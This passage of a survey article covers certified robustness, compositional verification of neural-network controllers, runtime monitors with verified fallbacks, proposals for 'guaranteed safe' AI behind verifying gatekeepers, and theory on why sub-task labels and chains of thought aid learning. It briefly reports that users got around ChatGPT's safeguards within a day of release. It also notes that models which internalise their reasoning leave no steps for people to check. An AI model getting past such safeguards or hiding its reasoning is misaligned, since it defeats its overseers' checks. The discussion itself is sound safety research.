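| Proved robust (first 500 images) | 1.2% | 64.4% |

The two networks have the same layers and resist attacks about equally well, but a verifier could prove the first network robust on almost none of the images.

The architecture provides no guarantee here, so a verifier still has to check every image. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) spent 1,311 hours verifying the CIFAR-10 networks they trained with one method at 2/255. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours without changing which networks offered the best trade-offs.

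### The cost in accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly, with a proof that no allowed change alters the label. The table shows some of the best results. "Distance" means a limit on the total Euclidean change, and "each value" means a separate limit on the change to every value. LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) and SortNet, a 2022 design made of sorting units, both have a Lipschitz constant of 1. AD-CERT (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026) and MTL-IBP are certified training methods. The MTL-IBP results use Kaulen and colleagues' tuning.

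| Images | Allowed change | Network or method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Distance 36/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance 108/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | Distance 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Distance 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| MNIST digits | Each value 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Each value 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% |
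| CIFAR-10 | Each value 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Each value 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Each value 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.8% | 30.7% |

For comparison, the best unrestricted networks exceed 99% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 90% on ImageNet, although they usually learn from far more images.

The certified training results are probably somewhat too high. Researchers commonly tune these methods on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues almost always got worse results when they tuned on separate images. Reporting a single result also leaves out the trade-off between standard and certified accuracy. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues found one network with 82.0% standard and 64.1% certified accuracy, and another with 79.9% and 64.5%.

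### Why accuracy falls

Researchers disagree about how much of the loss comes from loose bounds, from the limits of the architectures, or from a real conflict between robustness and accuracy.

Loose bounds in the final check explain little of the shortfall in certified accuracy. At a perturbation size of 2/255, AD-CERT's network withstood attacks on 68.4% of images and the verifier proved 65.1% robust, so a perfect verifier could add at most 3.3 percentage points. At 8/255, it could add less than one point.

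Bounds have a larger effect during training, but networks trained directly on tighter bounds do worse than those trained on intervals. This may be because tighter bounds change more abruptly as the weights change, which makes gradient descent harder. Giving the bounds less weight has helped more. At 2/255, interval training alone reached 67.5% standard and 56.0% certified accuracy, well below AD-CERT, which combines intervals with adversarial examples. When Melis and colleagues reduced the weight on the interval bounds from 5% to 0.05% on Tiny ImageNet, certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

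At 8/255, the same combination raised certified accuracy only from 35.3% to 35.8%. SortNet reached 40.4%, which suggests that the type of unit matters at this size of change, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation there. But SortNet certifies only 56.9% at 2/255, so sorting units are not better in general.

Size and training data also limit the certified accuracy of networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1. When Hu and colleagues made the layers four times as wide, certified accuracy at distance 1 on 400 ImageNet classes rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, enlarging the network from 64 million to 256 million parameters lowered certified accuracy at distance 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, which they attribute to too few training images. Adding artificially generated images raised it to 54.9%.

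There is some evidence that robustness and accuracy conflict, because networks trained to be robust lose accuracy even when no proof is required. The adversarially trained networks that Melis and colleagues used as teachers had a standard accuracy of 88.7% when trained against changes of 2/255 and 73.6% when trained against changes of 8/255. However, Brau and colleagues cite a network trained on 300 million generated images that withstood attacks on 74% of CIFAR-10 test images, also at 8/255. Unless the attacks missed many weaknesses, a conflict between robustness and accuracy cannot explain why certified accuracy has stopped at about 40%.

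### Separate modules or restricted building blocks?

None of these guarantees requires separately trained modules or parts with distinct jobs. Gradient descent trains all of LipNeXt's layers together, and the proof doesn't depend on knowing what the values between them mean. It works because no layer can move two inputs further apart. Restricting the building blocks is enough to make the proof possible, much as Hyperkernel's limit on loops made its code easier to verify.

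Even that restriction is unnecessary if a probabilistic guarantee is enough. Randomised smoothing runs any classifier on many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, and the amount of noise limits how quickly the vote can change as the image changes. According to Hu and colleagues, this takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, and the chance of a false certificate is usually below 0.1%.

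But restricted building blocks help only with specifications that every layer can preserve or a final layer can enforce. A limit on how much the output can change is easy to carry from one layer to the next, but nobody can divide a requirement such as "brake if there is a pedestrian ahead" among the layers without knowing which values in each layer represent a pedestrian.

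## Systems that combine networks with provable parts

Although engineers cannot specify which images contain a pedestrian, they can specify that a car must not hit one, for example by requiring that the two always stay at least a metre apart in a model of the street. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend specifying safety for a whole driving system when its object detector has no specification of its own. The proof then covers a loop in which a network chooses an action, the car moves and the sensors produce new inputs. This proof still needs some fact about the network, or a component that can overrule the network.

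### A proved contract on the network's output

In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Zhou and Tripakis (2024) verified small networks that steer an object through a two-dimensional maze. At each step, the network reads the object's position (x, y) and outputs two numbers, a and b, and the object moves to (x + 0.1a, y + 0.1b). The specification requires x to stay between 0.22 and 0.98 and y between 0.54 and 0.98, however long the system runs.

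Zhou and Tripakis chose a slightly smaller rectangle as the invariant, with x from 0.25 to 0.95 and y from 0.55 to 0.95, and then had to prove that no step leads out of it. A general solver can express the network and the movement rule in one formula, but it becomes very slow as the network grows. Specialised network verifiers are faster, but they could not express the movement rule. Zhou and Tripakis therefore put a contract, which they call a bridge, between the network and the movement rule. A network verifier proves that the network's outputs satisfy the bridge everywhere in the rectangle, and a general solver proves that every move the bridge allows ends inside the rectangle.

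The bridge has to include the position x as well as the output a. A bridge that only restricts a to between −1 and 1 is too weak, because a = 1 at x = 0.95 would move the object to 1.05. But the proof for x succeeds if a is between 0 and 1 when x is below 0.6, and between −1 and 0 otherwise. The tool finds such conditions by starting with the whole rectangle and halving it in each dimension wherever the proof fails.

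The table shows times for networks with two layers.

| Units per layer | Checking the whole system | Checking with a bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 s | 0.7 s |
| 48 | 410 s | 0.5 s |
| 56 | 1,204 s | 0.4 s |
| 64 | Over an hour | 0.8 s |
| 1,024 | Over an hour | 1.9 s |

The bridge method took at most 5.2 seconds in each of the 18 experiments, including the half in which the length of each move varied unpredictably. It also showed that one network could move the object out of the rectangle. Much of the gain probably comes from using a suitable tool for each half, since the whole-system check used only the general solver. Another tool, NNV, checked 50 steps with the largest network in a few seconds, but only an invariant covers a run of any length. Zhou and Tripakis wrote the invariant by hand, and it does not show that the object ever reaches its goal.

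### When nobody can specify the input

The maze networks receive exact coordinates, whereas a driving system receives images. A useful contract for its pedestrian detector would be "if there is a pedestrian within 50 metres, report one", but nobody can write "there is a pedestrian" as a condition on pixels. Engineers can still prove that the car stops in time if the detector reports every pedestrian, but that proof does not cover a pedestrian the detector misses, perhaps because they are carrying a large umbrella.

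In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose stating such assumptions explicitly in a contract at the interface. Along with the label "pedestrian", the detector would output its evidence, an estimate of its uncertainty and the conditions under which it should be reliable. Outside those conditions it would output "unknown", and the planner could slow the car down. They stress that writing such a contract does not guarantee that the detector meets it.

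Developers can test a contract in a simulator, which contains the true position of every pedestrian. If the contract holds in all of 1,000 randomly chosen simulated scenes, a standard statistical method gives 99.9% confidence that it holds in at least 99.3% of such scenes, though real streets may differ from the simulated ones.

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) built *ScenicProver*, a tool that combines tests like these with proofs. Their main example is an emergency braking system that must keep a minimum distance from the car in front. The system takes the median of distance readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. They assume that the manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy when the car ahead is wide enough and the laser's when there is no rain or snow. If both are accurate to within half a metre, the median is too, however wrong the camera is. For example, if the true distance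 is 20 metres and the readings are 19.7, 20.4 and 35, the median is 20.4.

This argument covers the 35% of scenes in which both guarantees apply, so Vin and colleagues could spend all their simulation time on the other 65%. Lean checked the proofs about the median and the braking rule. Vin and colleagues assumed without testing that the brakes work as intended at least 99% of the time. Their second example is a drone flying in wind that must stay clear of a wall and the floor. The table shows the lower bounds on success proven after eight hours of simulation.

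| System | Scenes that need no testing | Testing the whole system | Combining proofs and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 35% | 91.55% | 94.59% |
| Drone | 53% | 99.61% | 99.81% |

For braking, the combined method reached a better bound in 15 minutes than whole-system testing did in eight hours. For the drone, it halved the maximum failure rate from 0.39% to 0.19%, about the reduction expected when half the scenes need no testing. But the combined method treats the sensor guarantees as certain, so its bounds do not hold if a manufacturer's guarantee is wrong. The sensors are also only stand-ins for real perception. The simulated camera, for example, returns the true distance plus random noise, so these results do not show how well the method works with a trained detector.

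### From an error rate to a system guarantee

ScenicProver combines contracts by adding their failure rates. If the perception contract holds in 96% of runs and the braking contract in 99%, both hold in at least 95% of runs, because in the worst case the failures occur in different runs and add up to 5%. This bound is valid whether or not the failures are related.

Errors can also accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if a system is proved safe for n steps, relative to a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then it is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a detector that runs ten times a second and makes one error per million frames, this bound is 96.5% after an hour (36,000 frames). With an error rate of 1%, it falls to 37% after ten seconds. A proof that needs every frame to be right is therefore of little use with an ordinary detector.

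Engineers can instead design the car to tolerate some errors. Suppose they prove that the car stops in time if the detector finds the pedestrian in at least one of three consecutive frames. If the detector misses the pedestrian in 1% of frames and the misses are independent, it misses all three with probability 0.01³, or one in a million.

Frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a person half hidden by a van in one frame is usually still half hidden in the next. If a miss is followed by another miss 90% of the time, the probability of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081, or about one in 123. That is 8,100 times the one-in-a-million probability if misses were independent. The detector still misses 1% of frames overall, so testing it on unrelated photographs would not reveal that its misses cluster. If engineers know only the 1% figure, the lowest upper limit they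 can prove for the probability of three misses in a row is also 1%.

One remedy is to measure how often the detector fails during a whole encounter. ScenicProver counts each simulated run as one test, so its bounds account for any correlation over time that the simulator reproduces. Failures of backup sensors can also be correlated, because thick fog can impair a camera and a laser together. Two sensors that each fail once in 1,000 cases would fail together once in a million cases only if their failures were independent.

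### A verified fallback

Zheng and colleagues also recommend Simplex, an older arrangement that does not rely on the network being right. The network controls the system while a runtime monitor checks whether a simpler, verified controller could still keep the system safe. The simpler controller takes over before it would lose that ability.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so the car needs 40 metres to stop. The monitor checks every tenth of a second, and between checks the network could increase the car's speed by at most 0.3 metres per second. In that case the car would travel about 2 metres before the next check and then need 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor therefore leaves the network in control only if the obstacle is at least 43.3 metres away, rounding up.

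The invariant is that the fallback can still stop the car before the obstacle. The monitor's rule preserves this invariant whatever the network does, and braking preserves it after the switch to the fallback. The proof depends on the car's maximum acceleration but not on the network's weights, much as CompCert's proof does not depend on the unverified code that assigns registers.

However, the monitor must measure the distance to the obstacle. If it relies on the same detector as the network, it will miss the same pedestrians. A radar could treat every object as an obstacle without classifying it, but then the car might brake hard for a plastic bag. Zheng and colleagues point out that some properties cannot be monitored, because they depend on hidden physical states or future events.

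A suitable fallback must also exist. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off the controller of a moving car is not safe. An aircraft cannot simply stop either. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) write that a safe controller may be hard to write for complex tasks. They instead verified the networks directly, one sub-task at a time.

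### A controller divided into sub-tasks

Ivanov and colleagues studied a simulated racing car that must complete a track without hitting the walls. The car measures its distance from the walls with lasers. They built tracks from five types of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. They trained one network on the 90-degree right turn and another on the 120-degree right turn. The car uses mirrored versions of these networks for left turns and the 90-degree network for straights. Other networks estimate which type of segment the car is in.

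Their method applies Hoare's rule for consecutive lines of code to stretches of track. Each segment has a precondition, which is a small range of positions, directions and speeds at its entrance, and a postcondition at its exit. At the entrance, for example, the car must be about 0.75 to 0.83 metres from the left wall and pointing almost straight ahead. The proof has two parts:

- From any state that satisfies a segment's precondition, the car reaches the postcondition without touching a wall.
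- Every segment's postcondition implies the precondition of every segment that could come next.

Together these prove that the car can safely complete any sequence of the five segments, including tracks nobody has designed yet. The proof covers the combined behaviour of the networks, including moments when the car misidentifies a segment and uses the wrong network. An algorithm found the preconditions and postconditions from simulated drives.

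Verifying the four turns took about 36,500 hours of computation. Ivanov and colleagues split each turn into 1,000 cases, which took 6 to 12 hours each on average, and ran them in parallel on an 80-core machine. About 5% of the time went to analysing the networks, and the rest to analysing the car's motion and the walls that each ray might hit. The system reads its sensors ten times a second, so the car can be up to 25 centimetres into a new segment before it switches networks. When Ivanov and colleagues ignored this delay, verifying the turns took about 208 hours.

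These figures cannot be compared with a verification time for the whole system, because there was no working single-network controller to verify. Ivanov and colleagues trained single networks with up to 256 units per layer on a full track, but none completed a lap. They acknowledge that a larger network or a different training signal might have succeeded. They also say that existing verifiers could not have handled tracks like these, because the verifiers' approximation errors accumulate over a long drive. Dividing the track avoids this, because each proof starts again from a small precondition.

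The simulated car has 21 laser rays instead of the real sensor's 1,081 because the computation needed for the proof grows exponentially with the number of rays. The proof also depends on a formula that calculates the length of each ray using the positions of the car and the straight walls around it. Nobody has a comparable formula for what a camera would record on a busy street.

### Should advanced AI be built this way?

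Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want to extend these methods to much more capable AI. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee produced by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The AI can remain a black box if the verifier checks its outputs before anyone acts on them. For example, a laboratory machine could make a DNA sequence proposed by an AI only if the verifier had shown that the risk of harm was below a fixed limit.

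Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing cannot give enough confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory.

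Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that building AI to provably meet human requirements is the only path that guarantees controlled artificial general intelligence. They also argue that people could require a safety proof for every action an AI recommends, even if the AI is inscrutable. Dalrymple and colleagues more cautiously present their approach as one of several worth funding. They accept that researchers might instead obtain guarantees by extracting an understandable decision procedure from a network and verifying that procedure.

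Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, now proposes that people use the most powerful networks to write ordinary code with a proof, and deploy only the code. In his group's tests, AI produced verified programs from human specifications in 82% of cases in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The agents in *Vero* have since done much better in Lean, on other tasks. Tegmark conjectures that more capable networks will be able to turn more of their knowledge into code. But the code still needs a specification, and nobody can yet write one for recognising pedestrians.

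**World models.** *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that nobody could prove an advanced AI safe even if it were. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that such proofs were feasible for any AI people could actually build and warned that a revision of physics could make a proof irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current physics is accurate enough for the conditions in which AI systems operate, and that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They would also monitor the system as it runs and switch to a backup if observations contradicted the model. They argue that every other approach to safety also makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

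They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This is plausible, but people might still be unable to read or check those models. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that human behaviour is hard to model, since an accurate model of people would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest instead listing a range of things people might do and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. The guarantee then depends less on predicting people, but it may rule out useful actions. For example, a car that had to be safe even if any pedestrian might step into the road at any moment could hardly drive through a town.

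**Specifications.** Harmful advice is hard to define, partly because whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person who receives it. A simpler measure may work in ordinary cases but fail once a capable AI optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that this is a serious problem but reply that most other approaches also need a formal statement of what the AI should do. They suggest that AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. They also point to tasks with simple specifications, such as building a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Such systems would be useful, but they are much closer to verified software than to a safe general assistant.

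**Competitiveness.** A developer who skips the proofs can release a product sooner. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that developers would do much of the work only once, because they could reuse the specifications and tools for each new AI, whereas they have to repeat tests every time. This is convincing for software, where proofs are already becoming easier to produce, but less so for a general assistant, because nobody yet has a specification to reuse.

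The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Safeguarded AI, a large programme based on these ideas. It began in 2024 under Dalrymple to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably gain the necessary skills anyway.

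The programme's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI* by its current director, Nora Ammann, moves the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will instead try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Its specification would not need to define harm or model human behaviour.

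## Why training in parts can succeed where end-to-end training fails

Ivanov and colleagues trained several single networks to drive their simulated car, and none completed a lap, although a larger network might have. For some simpler tasks, researchers have worked out exactly why end-to-end training fails.

### A task with no partial credit

In a parity task, someone secretly chooses some of d input bits. The answer is +1 if an even number of the chosen bits are 1, and −1 if an odd number are. For example, if the chosen bits are the first, third and fourth, all three are 1 in the input 10110, so the answer is −1. The learner sees random inputs with their answers and has to predict the answers for new inputs.

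There are 2^d possible choices of bits, and any two of them give the same answer on exactly half of all inputs. A learner that has found every chosen bit except one therefore does no better than chance, because its prediction is right when the missing bit is 0 and wrong when it is 1. The task is like opening Simon's safe without the clicks, since a nearly correct combination scores no better than a random one.

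Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that gradient descent therefore gets almost no information about which bits matter. The gradient is the list of slopes of the error, one for each weight. Let p(x) be the network's output for input x, h(x) the right answer, and g(x) the list of slopes of p(x) with respect to the weights. If the error is ½(p(x) − h(x))², the proof has three steps:

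1. The gradient is the average of (p(x) − h(x)) · g(x) over all inputs. This equals the average of p(x) · g(x), which is the same for every target, minus the average of h(x) · g(x). Only the part with h(x) contains information about the target.
2. For a single weight j, the average of h(x) · gⱼ(x) measures how strongly gⱼ correlates with the target. Different parities have zero correlation with each other, so they behave like perpendicular directions in space. A vector's squared components along perpendicular directions add up to at most its squared length. The squared correlations of gⱼ with all 2^d parities therefore add up to at most the average of gⱼ(x)².
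3. For a randomly chosen parity, the expected squared correlation is at most that average divided by 2^d. Adding this up over all the weights gives at most G²/2^d, where G² is an upper limit on the average squared length of g(x).

For d = 30, 2^d is about 1.07 billion, so the squared length of the informative part is at most about a billionth of G², and its length is typically no more than about G/33,000. Developers estimate the gradient from a batch of examples, and random variation in a batch of m examples can add noise with a squared length of about G²/m. For the informative part to match that noise, the batch would need about a billion examples, which is about the number of possible inputs.

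The proof makes no assumption about the architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not solve the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tested a network large enough to represent every parity. Training became harder as d increased, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

The limit depends on how many targets are possible. If exactly three of the 30 bits matter, there are only 4,060 possible targets and the limit is G²/4,060. If the designer knows in advance which bits matter, for example because all of them do, a suitable network can learn the task.

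The data also contain enough information to identify the chosen bits. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) points out that an algorithm can find them by solving a system of linear equations, with one equation per example. This method fails if some answers are wrong, and the best known algorithm for that case takes time that grows almost exponentially with d.

### Adding labels for the sub-tasks

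Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also built a task from parts that are easy to learn separately. Each input is a set of k small images, each showing a line that slopes up or down. The answer is +1 if an even number of the lines slope down, and −1 otherwise. One part of the network scores each image, and another combines the k scores into an answer.

They trained this network end to end, using only the final answer, and separately with an added penalty for wrong scores on individual images. The penalty required a label for the slope of each line. With these labels, the network found a good solution within 2,500 steps for every k they tried. End-to-end training succeeded with one or two images but failed completely with three or more, even after 20,000 steps.

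A simplified calculation shows why the number of images matters so much. Suppose the network multiplies the scores together, and before training each score has a correlation of 0.1 with the true slope. Improving the score for one image helps the final answer only to the extent that the other scores are already right. The useful signal for that image is a tenth as strong with two images as with one, and a hundredth as strong with three. A label for each slope removes this dependence.

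Measurements on the untrained network fit this explanation. With three or more images, the useful part of the end-to-end gradient was so small compared with the noise that rounding errors could hide it. Çağlar Gülçehre and Yoshua Bengio had attributed a similar result in an earlier experiment to local minima, where every small change to the weights increases the error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the cause is instead an uninformative gradient.

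Labels can also help when the gradient is informative but noisy. In another of their experiments, a network reads a simulated news item and divides money among up to 500 shares. The news predicts the price of one share, and the others move at random. Training on the profit gives the right gradient on average, but with 500 shares, the gradient's variance at the start of training is roughly 500 times what it would be with a label that names the right share.

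### Failures without parity

End-to-end training can fail on tasks unrelated to parity. Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, built a module with 94 weights that receives one of ten symbols, passes it through a layer of four units and must output the same symbol. One module is easy to train. When he stacked several and trained them together, each extra module multiplied the training time by about ten. With five modules, eight of ten runs had not succeeded after a billion gradient computations.

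Adding these modules to a working network could stop it from learning. A network that read handwritten digits with about 99.3% accuracy on its own learned nothing with four copying modules on top, although they only had to pass its answer along. Starting the digit reader with well-trained filters did not help. The gradient that reaches each module depends on the weights of all the others, so a module gets little useful guidance while the others are still random.

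He also trained a simulated robot that plans five moves ahead. One module predicts the result of each move, and another chooses the moves. Training them together succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot learned to turn on the spot, which avoided penalties but never reached the goal. Each module learned without trouble when the other was already trained, or when the prediction module was trained on random moves.

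Glasmachers calls his examples somewhat contrived. Developers routinely train networks with over 100 layers end to end, so depth alone does not make end-to-end training fail. His results show that it can fail even when every part is small and easy to learn, but not how often this happens in practice.

### A proof that labels can be enough

The parity results show that gradient descent fails without sub-task labels, but do not guarantee that it succeeds with them. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) provides such a guarantee.

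They used a parity task in which half of the input bits matter. With 32 bits, for example, 16 are relevant. The first eight labels give the parity of each of eight pairs of relevant bits. Combining these results in pairs gives four more labels, then two, then the final answer. That makes 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 labelled steps, including the answer.

Each step depends on only two earlier values. There are about 601 million ways to choose 16 bits out of 32, but only 496 ways to choose a pair. By the argument above, the limit on the informative part of the squared gradient rises from G²/601 million for the final answer to G²/496 for the first pair. A higher limit does not guarantee that training works, but Wies and colleagues proved that a simple recurrent network can learn the task with these labels, and that the number of examples and training steps it needs grows only polynomially with the number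 of bits.

During training, the network receives the correct results of the earlier steps. When people use it, it has to rely on its own results, so one mistake can make every later step wrong. Suppose each step is wrong on 0.1% of inputs when it receives correct earlier results. If a run goes wrong, the first wrong step received only correct results, so the final error rate over 15 steps is at most 15 × 0.1% = 1.5%. This is the union bound, which ScenicProver also uses to combine its contracts. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1.49%, so the bound is close. For a chain of 1,000 steps, an error rate of 0.1% per step would give a bound of 100%, so each step would have to be much more accurate.

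The guarantee extends beyond parity to any function that a program can compute in polynomial time. A circuit of simple logic gates can compute any such function, and each gate depends on only a few earlier values, so the network can learn the function efficiently if the training data include every gate's output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible for any efficient algorithm to learn from the final answers alone. Encryption gives an idea of why, since a secure cipher's outputs look random to anyone without the key, but a list of every intermediate result would reveal the key.

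Wies and colleagues also tested parity on a transformer the size of the language model BERT-base. With 32 input bits, the transformer learned easily when given the extra labels, but had learned nothing from final answers alone after more than two million steps. Their lower bound for parity applies only to full gradient descent, which averages over all inputs at each step. Other researchers have shown that gradient descent on individual examples can learn parities efficiently from a complicated, specially designed starting point.

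### Chains of thought as labels

A language model's chain of thought is the text it writes between a question and its answer. Training a model on worked solutions is a form of intermediate supervision, because every written step is a target for the model to predict. Wies and colleagues cite an experiment by Maxwell Nye and colleagues in which writing out the intermediate calculations raised accuracy on eight-digit addition from about 35% to over 99%.

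*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that applies the same rule T times and gives the last result as its answer. A hundred worked solutions of 1,000 steps each contain 100,000 examples of the rule, while the final answers alone give only 100 examples of the result of applying it 1,000 times.

The number of examples needed depends on V, the VC dimension of the set of possible rules. V is the largest number of inputs for which the set contains a rule for every combination of yes-or-no answers. In the worst case, learning from final answers takes a number of examples proportional to V · T, whereas learning from worked solutions takes about V · log T. For T = 1,000, this is roughly a hundredfold reduction, ignoring constants. The reduction is not guaranteed, because some sets of rules can also be learned from few final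 answers.

The saving in computation can be much larger. Suppose the rule adds up weighted bits and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. Each step of a worked solution gives a linear inequality that the weights must satisfy, and standard methods solve systems of these inequalities quickly. Joshi and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can learn repeated rules of this kind from final answers alone, under assumptions that follow from, for example, the difficulty of breaking RSA encryption.

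*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves a general limit on how much data training on chains can save. For chains of M bits and an allowed error rate of ε, training on final answers needs at most about 40M/ε times as many examples as training on chains would need at the stricter error rate of ε/24. The final answers therefore contain enough information to learn from, but the learner used in the proof is impractical. It tries every possible chain for every question, then uses fresh answers to pick a good result. A group of 100 questions with 15-bit chains has 2^1500 combinations, which is too many for any computer to try.

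Chains also help when the data contain mistakes. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* considers a parity calculation in which each step may accidentally flip the result. If each step has a 1% chance of a flip, the answer after 100 steps is wrong about 43% of the time, which makes it almost useless as a label. But each step is still right 99% of the time, given the step before it.

The finished model does not have to write the steps out. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity from written steps and then give the answer directly. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses training that removes the written steps one level of the tree at a time. For 16 relevant bits this takes four stages, and the network learns to compute each level in one of its layers. The written steps help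 to train such a model, but its output includes none for people to check.

### When sub-task labels are missing or unhelpful

All of these methods need someone to supply the labels. To write the 15 labels for each parity example, a person has to know which 16 bits matter, and anyone who knows that could write the program instead. Labels are more useful when people can recognise a correct intermediate result but cannot write a program to produce it, as with pedestrians in a photograph.

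The labels also have to break the task into small enough steps. If the only extra label in the 32-bit task is the parity of eight of the relevant bits, there are still about 10.5 million ways to choose eight bits out of 32, so the gradient for that label contains very little information. The number of labels in Wies and colleagues' method grows with the number of bits, and they leave open whether a fixed number could give a similar advantage.

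*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes AdaBack, a training method that requires worked solutions but reveals only part of each one and has the model complete the rest. One task was a chain of small parities, each depending on three bits, so revealing the earlier results left only two unknown bits in the last parity. The model learned the task with AdaBack, but not with training on full solutions followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

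Even correct steps may not be worth learning. Joshi and colleagues constructed a set of rules whose end-to-end function is easier to learn than its steps. On each of D special inputs, each rule first outputs an arbitrary bit that a learner can find out only by seeing it. The next step always outputs 0, so the final answer is always 0 and can be learned without any examples, whereas learning the first step reliably takes at least D/2 examples.

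Ordinary tasks can have the same structure. A learner can tell whether 3,847 × 5,216 is even by looking at the last digits, without working through the whole multiplication. If it is judged only on its final answer, it can ignore unhelpful step labels, which a pipeline cannot do if its developers train each module to meet its own target. Separate training also loses "backward feature correction", in which training the later layers improves what the earlier ones have learned.

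### Labels or modules?

Many comparisons between training in parts and end-to-end training change several things at once. In the image experiment and the 32-bit parity test, the network was the same with and without the extra labels, so the improvement came from the labels, not from a more modular design. In Glasmachers's robot, the prediction module learned from the observed results of moves under both training methods, so the gain came from training the modules one after the other.

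An architecture can also speed up training without new labels. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks to find the bends in a line made of straight pieces, given its height at n = 100 points. To detect a bend, it is enough to take three neighbouring heights and subtract twice the middle one from the sum of the outer two. The result is 0 on a straight stretch. Heights 1, 2 and 2 give 1 − 2 × 2 + 2 = −1, because the slope falls from 1 to 0.

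A fully connected layer has 10,000 weights for this task, and training has to bring most of them to 0. A convolutional layer applies the same three weights at every position, so this structure is built in. The number of training steps grows at least as fast as n^3.5 for the fully connected layer and as n³ for the convolutional one. Because each calculation uses only three inputs, rescaling them so that they are uncorrelated is also practical, and the number of steps then no longer depends on n.

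Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, separated the effects of labels and modules directly. The task was to compute the last digit of a·b + c·d, where each letter is a digit from 0 to 9. Ootani used a transformer with about 12,000 parameters and compared three designs:

- a single network trained on 160 complete problems with their final answers
- the same kind of network trained on the same 160 problems, but also on the last digits of the two products
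- a pipeline with one network for multiplication and another for addition, each trained on 80 examples of its own operation

The table shows how many of ten runs reached at least 70% accuracy on new problems, with average accuracy in brackets. Weight decay is a training setting that keeps the weights small.

| Design | Weight decay 0.01 | Weight decay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, final answers only | 0 (20%) | 0 (21%) |
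| Single network with intermediate labels | 0 (27%) | 0 (31%) |
| Pipeline | 4 (70%) | 10 (89%) |

Intermediate labels alone made little difference here. Ootani attributes the pipeline's success to coverage. A set of 160 examples covers only 1.6% of the 10,000 possible complete problems, but 80 examples cover 80% of the 100 possible multiplications of two digits.

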